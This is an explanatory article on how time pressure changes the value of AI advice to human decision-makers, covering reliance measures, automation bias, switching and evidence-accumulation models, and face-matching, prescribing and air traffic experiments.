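# Time pressure and AI advice: when faster, AI-assisted decisions are better and when they are worse

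## Time pressure, AI advice and how reliance is measured

People often turn to an AI system when they have too little time to decide well alone. For example, a doctor in a crowded emergency department might read a computer's suggested diagnosis between two patients, or a passport officer might glance at a facial recognition result while the queue grows. The person still makes the decision and is responsible for it. Accurate advice can recover some of the accuracy lost to time pressure, but wrong advice may do more harm than usual because the person doesn't have time to check it.

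Most of the evidence on time pressure and AI advice comes from experiments in which people decide similar cases with and without advice, and with more or less time. In these experiments, "time pressure" refers to several different arrangements, and "reliance" refers to several measures that can move in opposite directions even when the underlying behaviour has not changed.

### The accuracy-time trade-off

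Hurrying makes people less accurate even when they have no adviser. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the first demonstration of this effect in choices to 1911. That year, the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two slightly unequal lines was longer and found that their accuracy varied systematically with the time they took.

The leading explanation for why people make more errors under time pressure is sequential sampling. A person keeps a running tally of noisy evidence and answers once the tally for one option reaches a threshold. A lower threshold leads to faster answers but more errors, because the noise has less time to average out. People in a hurry lower the threshold or run out of time before they reach it.

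Plotted against time, accuracy starts at chance, climbs steeply and then flattens. Researchers commonly fit this with an exponential approach to a limit:

accuracy above chance at time t = λ(1 − e^(−β(t − δ))), for t greater than δ

Here δ is the time a person needs before doing any better than guessing, β is the rate of improvement and λ is the ceiling. The accuracy-time trade-off is the slope of this curve, or the accuracy gained or lost for each unit of time spent on a decision. Losing a second can lower accuracy a lot where the curve is steep but barely changes it where the curve is flat. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They were right about 60% of the time after seeing the pair for 0.2 seconds and nearly 90% of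 the time after 2 seconds, which was about as good as with no limit. Other face-matching studies found lower accuracy at 2 seconds than at 8, 10 or 30, so the curve does not always flatten at the same point.

Time pressure means having less time for a decision than one would choose to take. Unaided accuracy is the share of decisions a person gets right in that same limited time without AI advice.

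### Four ways of being short of time

Experimenters can limit how long people see the evidence. In the study by Hua and colleagues, each pair of faces vanished after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, and participants could then take as long as they liked to answer. A response deadline instead limits the whole decision, including the time spent thinking. In the usual set-up, as Heitz describes it, participants get a tone or a message if they answer too late. Very short deadlines mostly produce guesses, and very long ones have little or no effect.

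A timer can also create pressure without a penalty. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave online participants logic puzzles in which they used a list of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. A clock counted down from 60 seconds on each puzzle, turned orange and then red, and ran on into negative numbers, but participants could ignore it without consequence. A second clock showed the time left in the whole shift. In the first of two experiments, participants without AI advice sped up from an average of 63 seconds a puzzle without the clocks to 41 with them, and scored about the same (0.58 and 0.59). This group was small, and its members worked both with and without the clocks, which matters because the effect lingered. Participants who began without a timer worked faster once one appeared and stayed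 fast after it disappeared, so a "no pressure" block that follows a pressured one may not be free of pressure.

The remaining arrangement is a quota, which limits the total time for a set of cases but not the time for each one. In *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016) had observers work through blocks of 40 face pairs, with average targets ranging from 10 to 2 seconds a pair. A display represented the queue and showed observers whether they were keeping up. They could spend longer on a hard pair and make up the time on easy ones. Border control works more like this than like a deadline on each case. At the time, the United Kingdom required that 95% of passengers from the European Economic Area clear immigration within 25 minutes of arrival. Fysh and Bindemann (2017) used the same kind of display in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching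 accuracy* and found that performance deteriorated at targets of 4 seconds. Under a quota, people choose which cases get less time, and advice can affect that choice as well as their answers.

A time limit does not always create time pressure. In the 2016 study, the slowest observer in the group that began with a 10-second target averaged 4.0 seconds a pair, so that target created no time pressure on the definition above. The 10-second condition of Hua and colleagues is also closer to an unhurried baseline than to mild pressure, since people who set their own pace usually match faces in 5 to 6 seconds. A target can also reduce accuracy without people running out of time. In the first experiment by Bindemann and colleagues, observers were behind schedule on only 0.54% of trials, but their accuracy still fell as the targets shortened.

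### Stakes and difficulty are separate matters

High stakes mean that a wrong answer has serious consequences, whether or not the person has long to think. A mistake on a tax return can be serious even when there is plenty of time to complete it, while a video game can demand fast decisions that matter little. Stakes change the threshold, which is how much evidence a person wants before answering. Heitz describes an experiment by the psychologist Fitts, who paid participants one point for a fast, correct answer and varied the penalties for other responses. When participants lost 0.5 points for a fast mistake and only 0.1 for a slow correct answer, they took their time. When Fitts reversed the two penalties, they hurried.

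Stakes also affect how people treat advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, reports that people accept wrong advice less readily when a correct answer matters a lot to them, as with an email to their boss, than when it matters little, as with judging the mood of a tweet. In an emergency room, where decisions are both urgent and high-stakes, the deadline may make people more likely to accept wrong advice while the stakes make them less likely to. An experiment that varies only time pressure cannot show the effect of the stakes.

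People take longer to reach a given accuracy on hard cases, and the highest accuracy they can reach may be lower, so 60 seconds can be ample for one puzzle and far too short for another. To separate the effects of difficulty and time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues wrote easy and hard puzzles of similar length and appearance and mixed them at random, both with and without timers.

### The order of advice and the ways it goes wrong

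In an advice-first arrangement, the person sees the AI's advice before deciding anything. In a judgment-first arrangement, the person commits to an answer, then sees the advice and may revise. The order affects behaviour. It also affects what researchers can measure, because only a judgment-first design records what the person thought before seeing the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a judgment-first design. Collecting unaided judgments in a separate session can partly make up for the missing record. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, and then, after a two-week break, to do so again with an AI's estimate available. The first estimates provide a baseline, though an expert's two estimates of the same image may differ for reasons unrelated to the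 advice.

Reliance is how far the final decision follows the advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, or worse than the best available answer. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice in favour of one's own wrong answer. The same person can overrely on advice in some decisions and underrely on it in others.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. It produces two kinds of error, which are easiest to see in an experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017). In the experiment, 120 medical students used a simulated prescribing system and could consult a drug reference at any time. Every scenario contained one harmful prescription.

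- An omission error occurs when the system raises no alert and the person misses the problem. Students missed the harmful drug in 49.1% of scenarios with no alert system at all, and in 77.8% when they had a system that failed to flag it.
- A commission error occurs when the person obeys a false alert. Students left out a safe drug in 7.4% of scenarios with no alert system and in 64.3% when the system wrongly warned against it.

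Students missed about half the harmful drugs even when they had no automated alerts, so the faulty system accounts for only 29 points of the 77.8%. Difficulty had no detectable effect in this study, as the errors were about as common in scenarios with six pieces of information as in those with seventeen.

Anchoring is the pull of a first piece of information on a later judgment. Adjusting away from the anchor takes effort, and someone short of time may stop too soon. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on an AI's estimate as a facet of automation bias, but the two don't always occur together. An anchored person may have examined all the evidence and still end up too close to the number they saw first. In a judgment-first arrangement, that number is the person's own, which may make it harder to give up.

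Complementarity means that a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. Advice can help a great deal without meeting this standard. In the face-matching study by Hua and colleagues, participants averaged 65.3% correct alone and 78.9% with advice from a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time.

### Measuring reliance

For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice:

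weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it, and a negative value means she moved away from it. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and small shifts can produce extreme values when the two are close. If she had started at 58% and ended at 55%, a shift of three points would have given −1.5. Many researchers clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, which, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, can mask the true size of the effect.

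Some movement towards advice is sensible. Rosbach and colleagues cite work that puts the rational weight of advice at around 0.5 when the advice is well-intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, and other work that finds people typically give it a weight of only about 0.3. A high weight of advice shows that the advice influenced people, which may be good or bad.

For choices between fixed options, researchers count how often people switch to the AI's answer and how often their final answer agrees with it. In an invented example, a person answers 100 yes-or-no cases, sees the AI's answer to each and may then revise. The AI is right on 90 cases, and its mistakes are unrelated to the person's. The person's first answers are right on 80 cases without time pressure and on 60 with it. In both conditions, the person switches to the AI's answer in exactly half of the disagreements where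 the AI is right and half of those where it is wrong.

| | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Initial answers correct | 80 | 60 |
| Disagreements with the AI | 26 | 42 |
| Switches to the AI's answer | 13 | 21 |
| Switch rate over all decisions | 13% | 21% |
| Switch rate over disagreements only | 50% | 50% |
| Overreliance rate | 60% | 70% |

In a yes-or-no task the two disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. Unhurried, that happens on 18 cases where the person errs and the AI does not, and on 8 where it is the other way round. In a hurry the numbers are 36 and 6. The switch rate over all decisions therefore climbs from 13% to 21%, although the person is no more deferential than before. There is simply more to disagree about. If p is the person's unaided accuracy and q the AI's, the share of disagreements is

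p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = q − p(2q − 1)

and this rises as p falls whenever the AI beats a coin toss. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, every ten points of accuracy lost to hurry add eight points of disagreement. Dividing switches by disagreements removes the effect. Published work does not always make clear which version it uses: Raees and Papangelis define the "switch fraction" as a share of decisions in their main text and as a share of initial disagreements in their appendix.

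The overreliance rate has a similar weakness, because it also counts mistakes the person had already made before seeing the advice. Swaroop and colleagues define it as the share of cases with wrong or second-best advice in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. The AI in the example is wrong ten times. Unhurried, the person starts out right on eight of those but switches to the AI's answer on four, and had already made the AI's mistake on the other two, so six of the ten final answers match. In a hurry, the person starts out right on only six, switches on three and had already made the AI's mistake on four, so seven match. The rate rises because more of the person's own mistakes happen to match the AI's. Such matches will be less common with five medicines to choose from, as in the alien puzzles. The appendix by Raees and Papangelis instead divides the number of correct answers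 abandoned for wrong advice by the number of all disagreements. With that formula, the same behaviour gives a rate that falls from 15% (4 of 26) unhurried to 7% (3 of 42) in a hurry.

Participants in the study by Hua and colleagues changed their answer on 14.8% of all trials after viewing the faces for 10 seconds and on 17.7% after viewing them for 2 seconds. The researchers call this greater reliance, but they also explain it by the poorer first answers, which gave people more occasion to change. The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much of the increase came from more disagreement with the system and how much from greater deference to it. Initial accuracy works out at about 68% with 10 seconds and 63% with 2, which implies that participants disagreed with the system on roughly 35% and 39% of trials if the errors were independent. They then changed their answer in about 42%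 of disagreements with 10 seconds and 45% with 2. On this estimate, a little over half of the increase came from extra disagreement, and the rest may be extra deference or noise.

Even a real rise in deference would not be a fault in itself. Someone whose own judgment has become less reliable has good reason to defer more often, provided the AI's accuracy is above break-even, the level at which access to its advice starts to make that person more accurate.

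## When following the advice beats deciding alone

The case for consulting an AI under time pressure has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Time pressure lowers a person's unaided accuracy.
2. Time pressure does not lower the AI's accuracy.
3. People under time pressure follow advice at least as often as people with time to spare.
4. Therefore, accurate advice raises accuracy most when time is short.

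Each premise is plausible but can fail. Two simple models of how advice enters a decision show how much depends on each premise. In both models, good advice is more valuable under time pressure, but bad advice does more harm under time pressure in only one of them.

### Where the argument can fail

Hurrying doesn't always reduce accuracy, and when it doesn't, advice has no lost accuracy to restore. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people solving puzzles cut their time by a third without becoming less accurate. A correlation between slowness and accuracy across people also doesn't show how much accuracy any one person would lose by hurrying. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, an experiment in which people had to pick out a hostile ship, participants who took more steps before deciding were more accurate (a correlation of 0.47), but they may simply have been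 more careful. With an automated aid, participants took about 16 steps instead of 20 and were more accurate.

AI advice may be less accurate when decisions are urgent, even though software gives the same answer to the same input however long its reader has. A hurried person may give it worse material, such as a blurred photograph or half a medical history, and urgent cases may be unlike the ones it learned from. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten sets of human decisions made with and without AI advice, including one from a study of fake hotel reviews in which the AI was right 87% of the time. The AI's developers had trained it on four-fifths of a collection of reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and tested it on the remaining fifth, so that figure is a poor guide to its accuracy on restaurant reviews, or on fakes by more skilful writers. If emergencies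 also bring unusual cases, the AI may become less accurate just when the person does.

Evidence on the third premise is mixed. Reading advice takes time, and someone in a hurry may skip it. In the face-matching study by Hua and colleagues, people changed their answers more often after a short look, but much of the increase probably came from disagreeing with the system more often. People usually rely on AI help more when they see it less often, but Swaroop and colleagues found that this "scarcity effect" disappeared under time pressure. Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between strong and weak performers in their readiness to take advice or their ability to tell good advice from bad. If hurried people resemble weak performers, their reliance may not change much, but the study compared different people and did not test time pressure.

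A further difficulty is that when the person and the AI make the same mistake, the advice confirms it. Such shared mistakes are common but easy to overlook. The four reliance outcomes in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) exclude them, because each requires the person's first answer to differ from the AI's. In the data of Berger and colleagues, the AI systems were right 77% of the time. The published rates of disagreement imply that people's own answers were right on about 73% of the cases the AI got right, but only about 57% of those it got wrong.

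Finally, the conclusion is about accuracy, which counts every mistake equally, even though a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary second scan.

### Advice after an initial answer

Suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question, sees the AI's answer and may then switch to it. Let h be the person's unaided accuracy, a the AI's accuracy and r the switch rate on disagreements. If the two make their mistakes independently, then

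aided accuracy = h + a(1 − h)r − (1 − a)hr

The middle term covers the errors that advice corrects, when the person is wrong, the AI is right and the person switches. The last term covers the errors that advice introduces, when the person gives up a right answer for a wrong one. Berger and colleagues use the same equation but allow different switch rates for right and wrong advice.

In the invented example used earlier to explain the switch rate, a = 0.9, r = 0.5, and h = 0.8 without time pressure or 0.6 with it. Without time pressure, advice corrects 9 wrong decisions in every 100 cases and makes 4 right ones wrong, which raises accuracy from 0.8 to 0.85. With time pressure, it corrects 18 and makes 3 wrong, which raises accuracy from 0.6 to 0.75. The gain from advice is therefore three times as large under time pressure, 15 percentage points instead of 5, with the same switch rate.

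| AI accuracy | Unhurried: 0.80 alone | Hurried: 0.60 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The equation simplifies to h + r(a − h), so advice moves the person's accuracy a fraction r of the way towards the AI's. This explains every result in the table. The break-even accuracy is the person's unaided accuracy, which is lower when they are in a hurry. An AI that is right 70% of the time therefore makes this person less accurate when they have plenty of time and more accurate when they are in a hurry. An AI no better than a coin toss makes them less accurate in both cases, but the loss is smaller in a hurry (5 points rather than 15) because their unaided accuracy is then closer to 50%.

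The argument would hold even with a weaker third premise. With a 90% accurate AI, each percentage point of the switch rate r adds 0.3 points to the hurried person's gain and only 0.1 to the unhurried person's. The hurried person's switch rate could fall from 50% to 17% and they would still gain 5 points, as much as the unhurried person.

Errors shared by the person and the AI don't reduce the gain from advice if people switch equally often to right and wrong advice, because the overlap removes as many harmful disagreements as helpful ones. Suppose the hurried person makes every one of the AI's mistakes as well as 30 others. Advice then corrects 15 cases in 100 instead of 18, but it introduces no errors instead of 3, so the gain is still 15 points. Overlap does lower the best accuracy the two could reach together. If person and AI err independently, someone who always knew which to believe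 would be right on 96% of these cases. With complete overlap, the maximum is 90%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares actual performance with a similar benchmark, the best result obtainable by combining the information in the two sets of predictions.

Whether consulting the AI helps can depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that abandoning a right answer for wrong advice does five times as much harm as failing to correct a mistake. With the 90% accurate AI, the unhurried person corrects 9 mistakes but abandons 4 right answers, for a net loss of 11 (9 − 20). The hurried person corrects 18 and abandons 3, for a net gain of 3 (18 − 15). Consulting the AI therefore helps slightly under time pressure but does harm without it. At a ratio of seven to one, it does harm in both cases.

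### When people can tell good advice from bad

People often reject wrong advice more readily than right advice, because they have some evidence of their own. Writing r₁ for the switch rate when the AI is right and r₂ for the rate when it is wrong gives

aided accuracy = h + a(1 − h)r₁ − (1 − a)hr₂

and the odds of the AI being right at break-even, a/(1 − a), become h/(1 − h) multiplied by r₂/r₁. The better people are at spotting wrong advice, the less accurate the AI has to be.

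Across their ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in 34% of cases when the AI was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of cases when the AI was wrong. With r₁ at 0.34 and r₂ at 0.20, break-even accuracy is about 0.70 for the person who is right 80% of the time alone and 0.47 for the one who is right 60% of the time. A 90% accurate AI would add 4.5 points to the first person's accuracy and 11 to the second's. The second would gain slightly even from an AI that was right half the time, because they would switch to its answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

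That last result assumes that people spot wrong advice as well in a hurry as they do with plenty of time, which is doubtful. If time pressure removed this ability altogether, the hurried person would switch in 34% of disagreements whether the AI was right or wrong. Their accuracy with the 90% accurate AI would barely change (0.70 instead of 0.71), because almost all of its advice is good, but with the coin-tossing AI a 1-point gain would become a 3-point loss.

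How often people follow advice is a poor measure of how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right on two-thirds of cases and a person who follows it on two-thirds. Their joint accuracy is 100% if the person overrides only wrong recommendations, but 33% if the person overrides only correct ones.

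Changes tested in experiments often lead people to follow more AI advice without helping them tell right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four conditions in which the AI was right on 75% of trials. In the condition with the least following, people followed 68% of right recommendations and 56% of wrong ones. In the condition with the most, they followed 77% and 64%. Accuracy was higher in the second condition, at about 67% compared with 62%, because right recommendations were three times as common as wrong ones. Both figures were below the 75% that people would have reached by accepting every recommendation.

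Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, describe complementarity between person and AI as a central promise of keeping a human in the loop. In the switching model, complementarity means that the pair is more accurate than either alone. This is impossible if r₁ and r₂ are equal, because aided accuracy then always lies between a and h. It becomes possible when people accept right advice more often than wrong advice, but time pressure can prevent it by lowering their unaided accuracy. If someone accepts 80% of the right advice they disagree with and 30% of the wrong advice, a 90% accurate AI raises their accuracy from 0.80 to 0.92, which is better than the AI alone. If time pressure lowers their unaided accuracy to 0.60, the same AI raises it to 0.87, which is a larger gain but worse than the AI alone.

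### Advice before any answer

When the AI's recommendation comes before the person has an initial answer, it affects how they form one. The drift diffusion model describes one way this could happen. In this sequential sampling model, a person choosing between two options keeps a single running tally of the evidence. The tally starts at zero and drifts towards the correct option at an average rate v, while noise pushes it up and down. The person answers when the tally reaches b on the correct side or −b on the wrong side. Under time pressure people lower b.

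Lowering the decision threshold can be sensible. *A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models* derives the threshold that earns the most reward per unit of time over a series of decisions. It is close to zero for decisions so noisy that waiting barely helps, and higher for those of moderate difficulty.

In this model, advice can give the recommended option a head start. The tally starts at a distance z from the middle, on that option's side, and then moves as before. Psychologists model other kinds of hint the same way. *Cortico-subthalamic connection predicts individual differences in value-driven choice bias*, for example, treats a valid cue as a shift in the starting point towards the correct threshold and an invalid cue as an equal shift away from it.

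With noise of variance 1 per unit of time, the chance of a correct answer from a starting point s is

accuracy = (1 − e^(−2v(b + s))) / (1 − e^(−4vb))

where s is 0 without advice, z with right advice and −z with wrong advice. The values below use v = 1 and z = 0.25, and are again illustrations.

| | Unhurried, b = 1 | Hurried, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Right advice | 0.94 | 0.90 |
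| Wrong advice | 0.79 | 0.46 |

When hurry halves the threshold, right advice raises accuracy by 17 points instead of 5, and wrong advice lowers it by 28 points instead of 9, which leaves the hurried person less accurate than a coin toss. The head start from the advice is the same size in both cases, but under hurry it covers half the distance to the threshold instead of a quarter, so the person gathers less evidence that could confirm or overturn the advice.

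To find the break-even accuracy, subtract the accuracy without advice from the accuracy with it. The equation above gives

gain from right advice = K(1 − e^(−2vz))

loss from wrong advice = K(e^(2vz) − 1)

where K = 1 / (e^(2vb) − e^(−2vb)). The threshold b appears only in K, which multiplies gain and loss alike. Lowering b from 1 to 0.5 raises K from 0.14 to 0.43 and so makes both about three times as large. Their ratio stays the same: the loss is always e^(2vz) times the gain, or 1.65 times in this example. Advice breaks even when a × gain = (1 − a) × loss, which gives

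break-even accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2vz))

With v = 1 and z = 0.25, this break-even accuracy is 0.62, with or without time pressure. An AI that is right 90% of the time raises the person's accuracy by 4 percentage points without time pressure and by 12 with it. An AI that is right half the time lowers it by 2 points without time pressure and by 5 with it. In this model, time pressure increases the gain from a good adviser and the loss from a bad one, but it doesn't change whether an adviser helps or hurts.

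The break-even accuracy given by the formula is also how accurate the person implicitly takes the AI to be. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* sets out the standard reading of the tally, in which the log odds of an option after seeing the evidence equal the log odds beforehand plus the weight of the evidence. A head start of z adds 2vz to the log odds, the same amount as believing that the AI is right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2vz)). If that probability is 62%, the head start makes the person more accurate when the AI is right 90% of the time and less accurate when it is right 55% of the time.

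If the person correctly judges how often the AI is right, advice doesn't affect accuracy, but it still saves time. With an AI that is right 62% of the time, the average decision shortens from 0.76 to 0.70 units of time at b = 1, and from 0.23 to 0.17 at b = 0.5. The saving is 0.06 units either way, but that is about a quarter of the hurried person's total at b = 0.5. The hurried person could use the saved time to set a higher threshold and decide more accurately.

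These results assume that people stop when they have enough evidence. With a viewing limit, they stop after a fixed time and choose the side the tally is on. The formulas are more complicated in this case, but the pattern is the same. With the same v and z, and time limits that give accuracies of 0.88 and 0.73 without advice, wrong advice lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points under the longer limit and 15 under the shorter one. Break-even accuracy is about 0.56 under both.

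### Does wrong advice cost more in a hurry?

In both models, accurate advice helps more under time pressure, but the models differ on whether wrong advice also does more harm. In the switching model, wrong advice lowers an unhurried person's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.40 and a hurried person's from 0.60 to 0.30, so time pressure reduces the harm from 40 percentage points to 30. In the head-start model, time pressure increases the harm from 9 points to 28.

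The difference comes from what each model holds constant. The switching model assumes that people give way to the advice in a fixed share of disagreements. Hurried people start with fewer right answers, so wrong advice can spoil fewer of them. The head-start model assumes that advice pushes people toward an answer with a fixed strength, while time pressure lowers the threshold for deciding. People then gather less evidence against the advice and have less chance to discover that it was wrong.

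In the switching model's terms, the head-start results at b = 1 mean that right advice corrects 46% of the answers that would have been wrong, and wrong advice changes 10% of the answers that would have been right. At b = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. Hurry increases the influence of all advice, but it increases the influence of wrong advice much more. In the switching model, wrong advice would also reduce a hurried person's accuracy more than an unhurried person's if time pressure raised deference, r, from 0.5 to above 0.67. Experiments would need to test whether deference rises that much.

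Advice could also affect the tally by making evidence for the recommended option build faster throughout the decision, instead of giving that option a head start. *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation* compares these two mechanisms for the influence of people's previous choices, and explains that changing the rate adds a bias that grows with time. Both mechanisms can produce the same share of each answer, so researchers need response times to distinguish them.

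Whether advice acts as a head start or changes v matters a great deal when time is short. Suppose right advice raises v from 1 to 1.33 and wrong advice lowers it to 0.67. At b = 1, accuracy is 0.94 with right advice and 0.79 with wrong advice, the same as with the head start. At b = 0.5, it is 0.79 and 0.66, compared with 0.90 and 0.46 with the head start, because a bias that needs time to build has less effect on a quick decision. Wrong advice lowers accuracy slightly less when time is short (7 points against 9), and the benefit of a 90% accurate AI grows only from 4.0 points to 4.7. Accurate advice still helps most when time is short, but the extra benefit is less than a point.

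### An air traffic experiment

*Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021) fits a model of this family to data from people using a decision aid. The 24 participants, students and members of the public, watched pairs of simulated aircraft approach a crossing point and judged whether they would pass within five nautical miles of each other. Each participant made 2,400 decisions over two days, half alone and half with a label beside the aircraft that read "conflict" or "non-conflict". The label was right 90% of the time, close to the participants' own accuracy.

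Participants were correct on 94% of trials when the aid was right and 73% when it was wrong, compared with 89% on matched trials without it in both cases. Averaged over all trials, the aid raised accuracy by about 3 points. On these figures, wrong advice lowered accuracy about three times as much as right advice raised it, so if people reacted the same way to another aid, it would have to be right about 76% of the time to avoid lowering accuracy overall. Participants who gained more from right advice also tended to lose more from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79), as one would expect if they differed mainly in how much weight they gave the aid.

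The study used a linear ballistic accumulator, a model in which each possible answer has its own tally and the first tally to reach its threshold determines the choice. Advice could speed up the tally for the recommended answer (excitation) or slow down the tally for the other answer (inhibition). Strong excitation is a safety risk because it could trigger an answer before the person had looked at the aircraft. Inhibition can't do this because evidence for the recommended answer still has to build up.

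Inhibition was much stronger than excitation. Its estimated effects were about 10 to 13 times their uncertainty, compared with 2 to 3 times for excitation. Response times were consistent with this. Right advice did not speed up correct answers (2.08 seconds with the aid and 2.03 without), but wrong advice slowed them from 2.02 to 2.48 seconds because it held back the tally for the right answer.

A reviewer suggested that participants might read the label first and start with a one-off step towards its answer, which is the head start described above. The researchers fitted a version of their model that allowed for this and found no support for it. The advice seems to have worked more like a change in the rate at which participants accumulated evidence. If the same happens under time pressure, the head-start figures overstate how much time pressure affects the value of advice. However, the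 accumulator and drift diffusion are different models, so the numbers don't transfer from one to the other.

The experiment did not create time pressure either. Participants had 8 seconds, usually answered in about 2, and missed the limit on only 0.17% of trials. Strickland and colleagues still warn that an aid that is sometimes wrong may be a poor choice where every second counts, because people take half a second longer on the trials where it is wrong. Under a strict deadline, that delay could leave a person with no answer or force a guess.

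The aid made participants more accurate but lowered their estimated score under the experiment's own payment scheme, which penalized some errors more than others. A correct answer earned one point and most errors lost one, but wrongly accepting the aid's advice lost nine. Participants didn't know the exact weights, though the instructions told them that this mistake carried a substantially larger penalty. Based on the average accuracies, participants would have scored about 62 points per 100 trials with the aid, compared with about 69 if they had ignored it and stayed at 89% accuracy.

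These penalties may also have made participants cautious about using the advice. The researchers suggest that people might let an aid influence their answers more directly if following its wrong advice had only minor consequences, or if they knew it was better than they were. *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of reliability in the same kind of task. When the aid was right 75% of the time, participants mostly treated it as an adviser. When it was right 95% of the time, they accumulated evidence directly from its recommendation, and those who trusted it more did this more. The more reliable aid raised accuracy more when it was right and caused more errors when it was wrong.

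The effect of advice may also depend on whether people are doing a second task. In *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which participants judged conflicts and, in some blocks, also watched for particular call signs. In the blocks with the extra task, the data favoured an inhibiting effect of advice over none by more than 500 to 1. In the other blocks, the ratio was almost exactly 1 to 1, which is no evidence either way. The data gave no support for excitation in either kind of block.

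## Accurate advice under a deadline

The face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues measured how much good advice restored the accuracy that people lost under time pressure. The air traffic experiment couldn't measure this because its participants had more time than they needed. In the face-matching experiment, each participant worked at three levels of time pressure and answered every question twice, before and after seeing the advice. The advice restored about half of the lost accuracy. It could have restored all of it, but participants kept roughly half of their mistakes even when the right answer was on the screen.

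### Faces seen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds

Hua and colleagues recruited 129 adults in the United States through an online platform and had them judge whether pairs of unfamiliar faces showed the same person. Of the 78 pairs, half showed the same person and half showed two different people. Each pair stayed on screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. The researchers split the pairs into three blocks of equal difficulty and rotated the blocks across the time limits, so different participants saw the same pair for different lengths of time. After the faces disappeared, participants answered "same" or "different" and marked the answer as a guess, probable or definite. They then saw their answer next to that of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again.

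The verdicts came from a real neural network, which classified all 78 pairs correctly. To create mistakes, the researchers reversed its verdict on six pairs that it had scored as close to borderline, two in each block. The simulated system was therefore right on 72 of 78 pairs, or 92.3%, and participants knew this figure from the instructions.

The overall rise from 65.3% to 78.9% breaks down by viewing time as follows. First-answer accuracy is calculated from final accuracy and the average of the two.

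| Viewing time | First answer | Final answer | Gain in points | Share of the gap to the system closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 | 50% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 | 51% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 | 49% |

Cutting the viewing time from 10 seconds to 2 lowered accuracy by 4.8 points without advice and by 2.2 points with it, so advice removed a little over half of the effect of hurry. People who saw the faces for 2 seconds and then got advice were right 10 points more often than people who saw them for 10 seconds and got none, which is the relevant comparison for someone choosing between a longer look and a second opinion.

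The last column shows why the gain was largest at 2 seconds. Participants always closed about half the gap between their own accuracy and the system's, and that gap was widest after a 2-second look. The switching model predicts this constant share if time pressure doesn't change how readily people switch. Participants would have had to close about 58% of the gap at 2 seconds, instead of 50%, for time pressure to have had no effect on final accuracy.

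The difference in gain between 2 and 10 seconds was statistically significant but small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gain at 5 seconds did not differ reliably from either. The researchers also disclose an earlier experiment, with a large sample and a plan registered in advance, whose results were in the same direction but not significant. They suspect that the short Glasgow Face Matching Test 2 was too easy, because participants did unexpectedly well on it without help. For the second experiment, they chose harder pairs of faces and dropped the easiest ones.

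Their explanation is plausible, since advice can help less when people are already nearly as accurate as the system. But they reached it after seeing the results, and the extra benefit of advice under time pressure has shown up clearly in only one of the two experiments. The evidence that advice helps at all is much stronger, with gains of 12 points or more at every viewing time.

The time limits applied only to viewing the faces. A border officer with a queue also has less time to weigh the advice, though the officer can look at the traveller again. The participants were members of the public, not trained operators of facial recognition systems. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, a study of the automatic recognition system used in Italy, reports that such operators usually have time to deliberate and check their answers repeatedly. Still,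 Rosbach and colleagues found a similar pattern among pathologists, who are experts in another field. They report that time pressure clearly worsened the pathologists' unaided estimates, and that this decline was less evident when the pathologists had an AI's estimate.

### Refusing advice that was right

Copying the system every time would have given 92.3% accuracy, so relying on their own judgment lowered participants' accuracy by 13.4 points. In 10,062 trials, participants switched to the system's answer 1,513 times when it was right, which raised accuracy by 15.0 points, and 138 times when it was wrong, which lowered it by 1.4 points. They switched away from the system's answer only about nine times.

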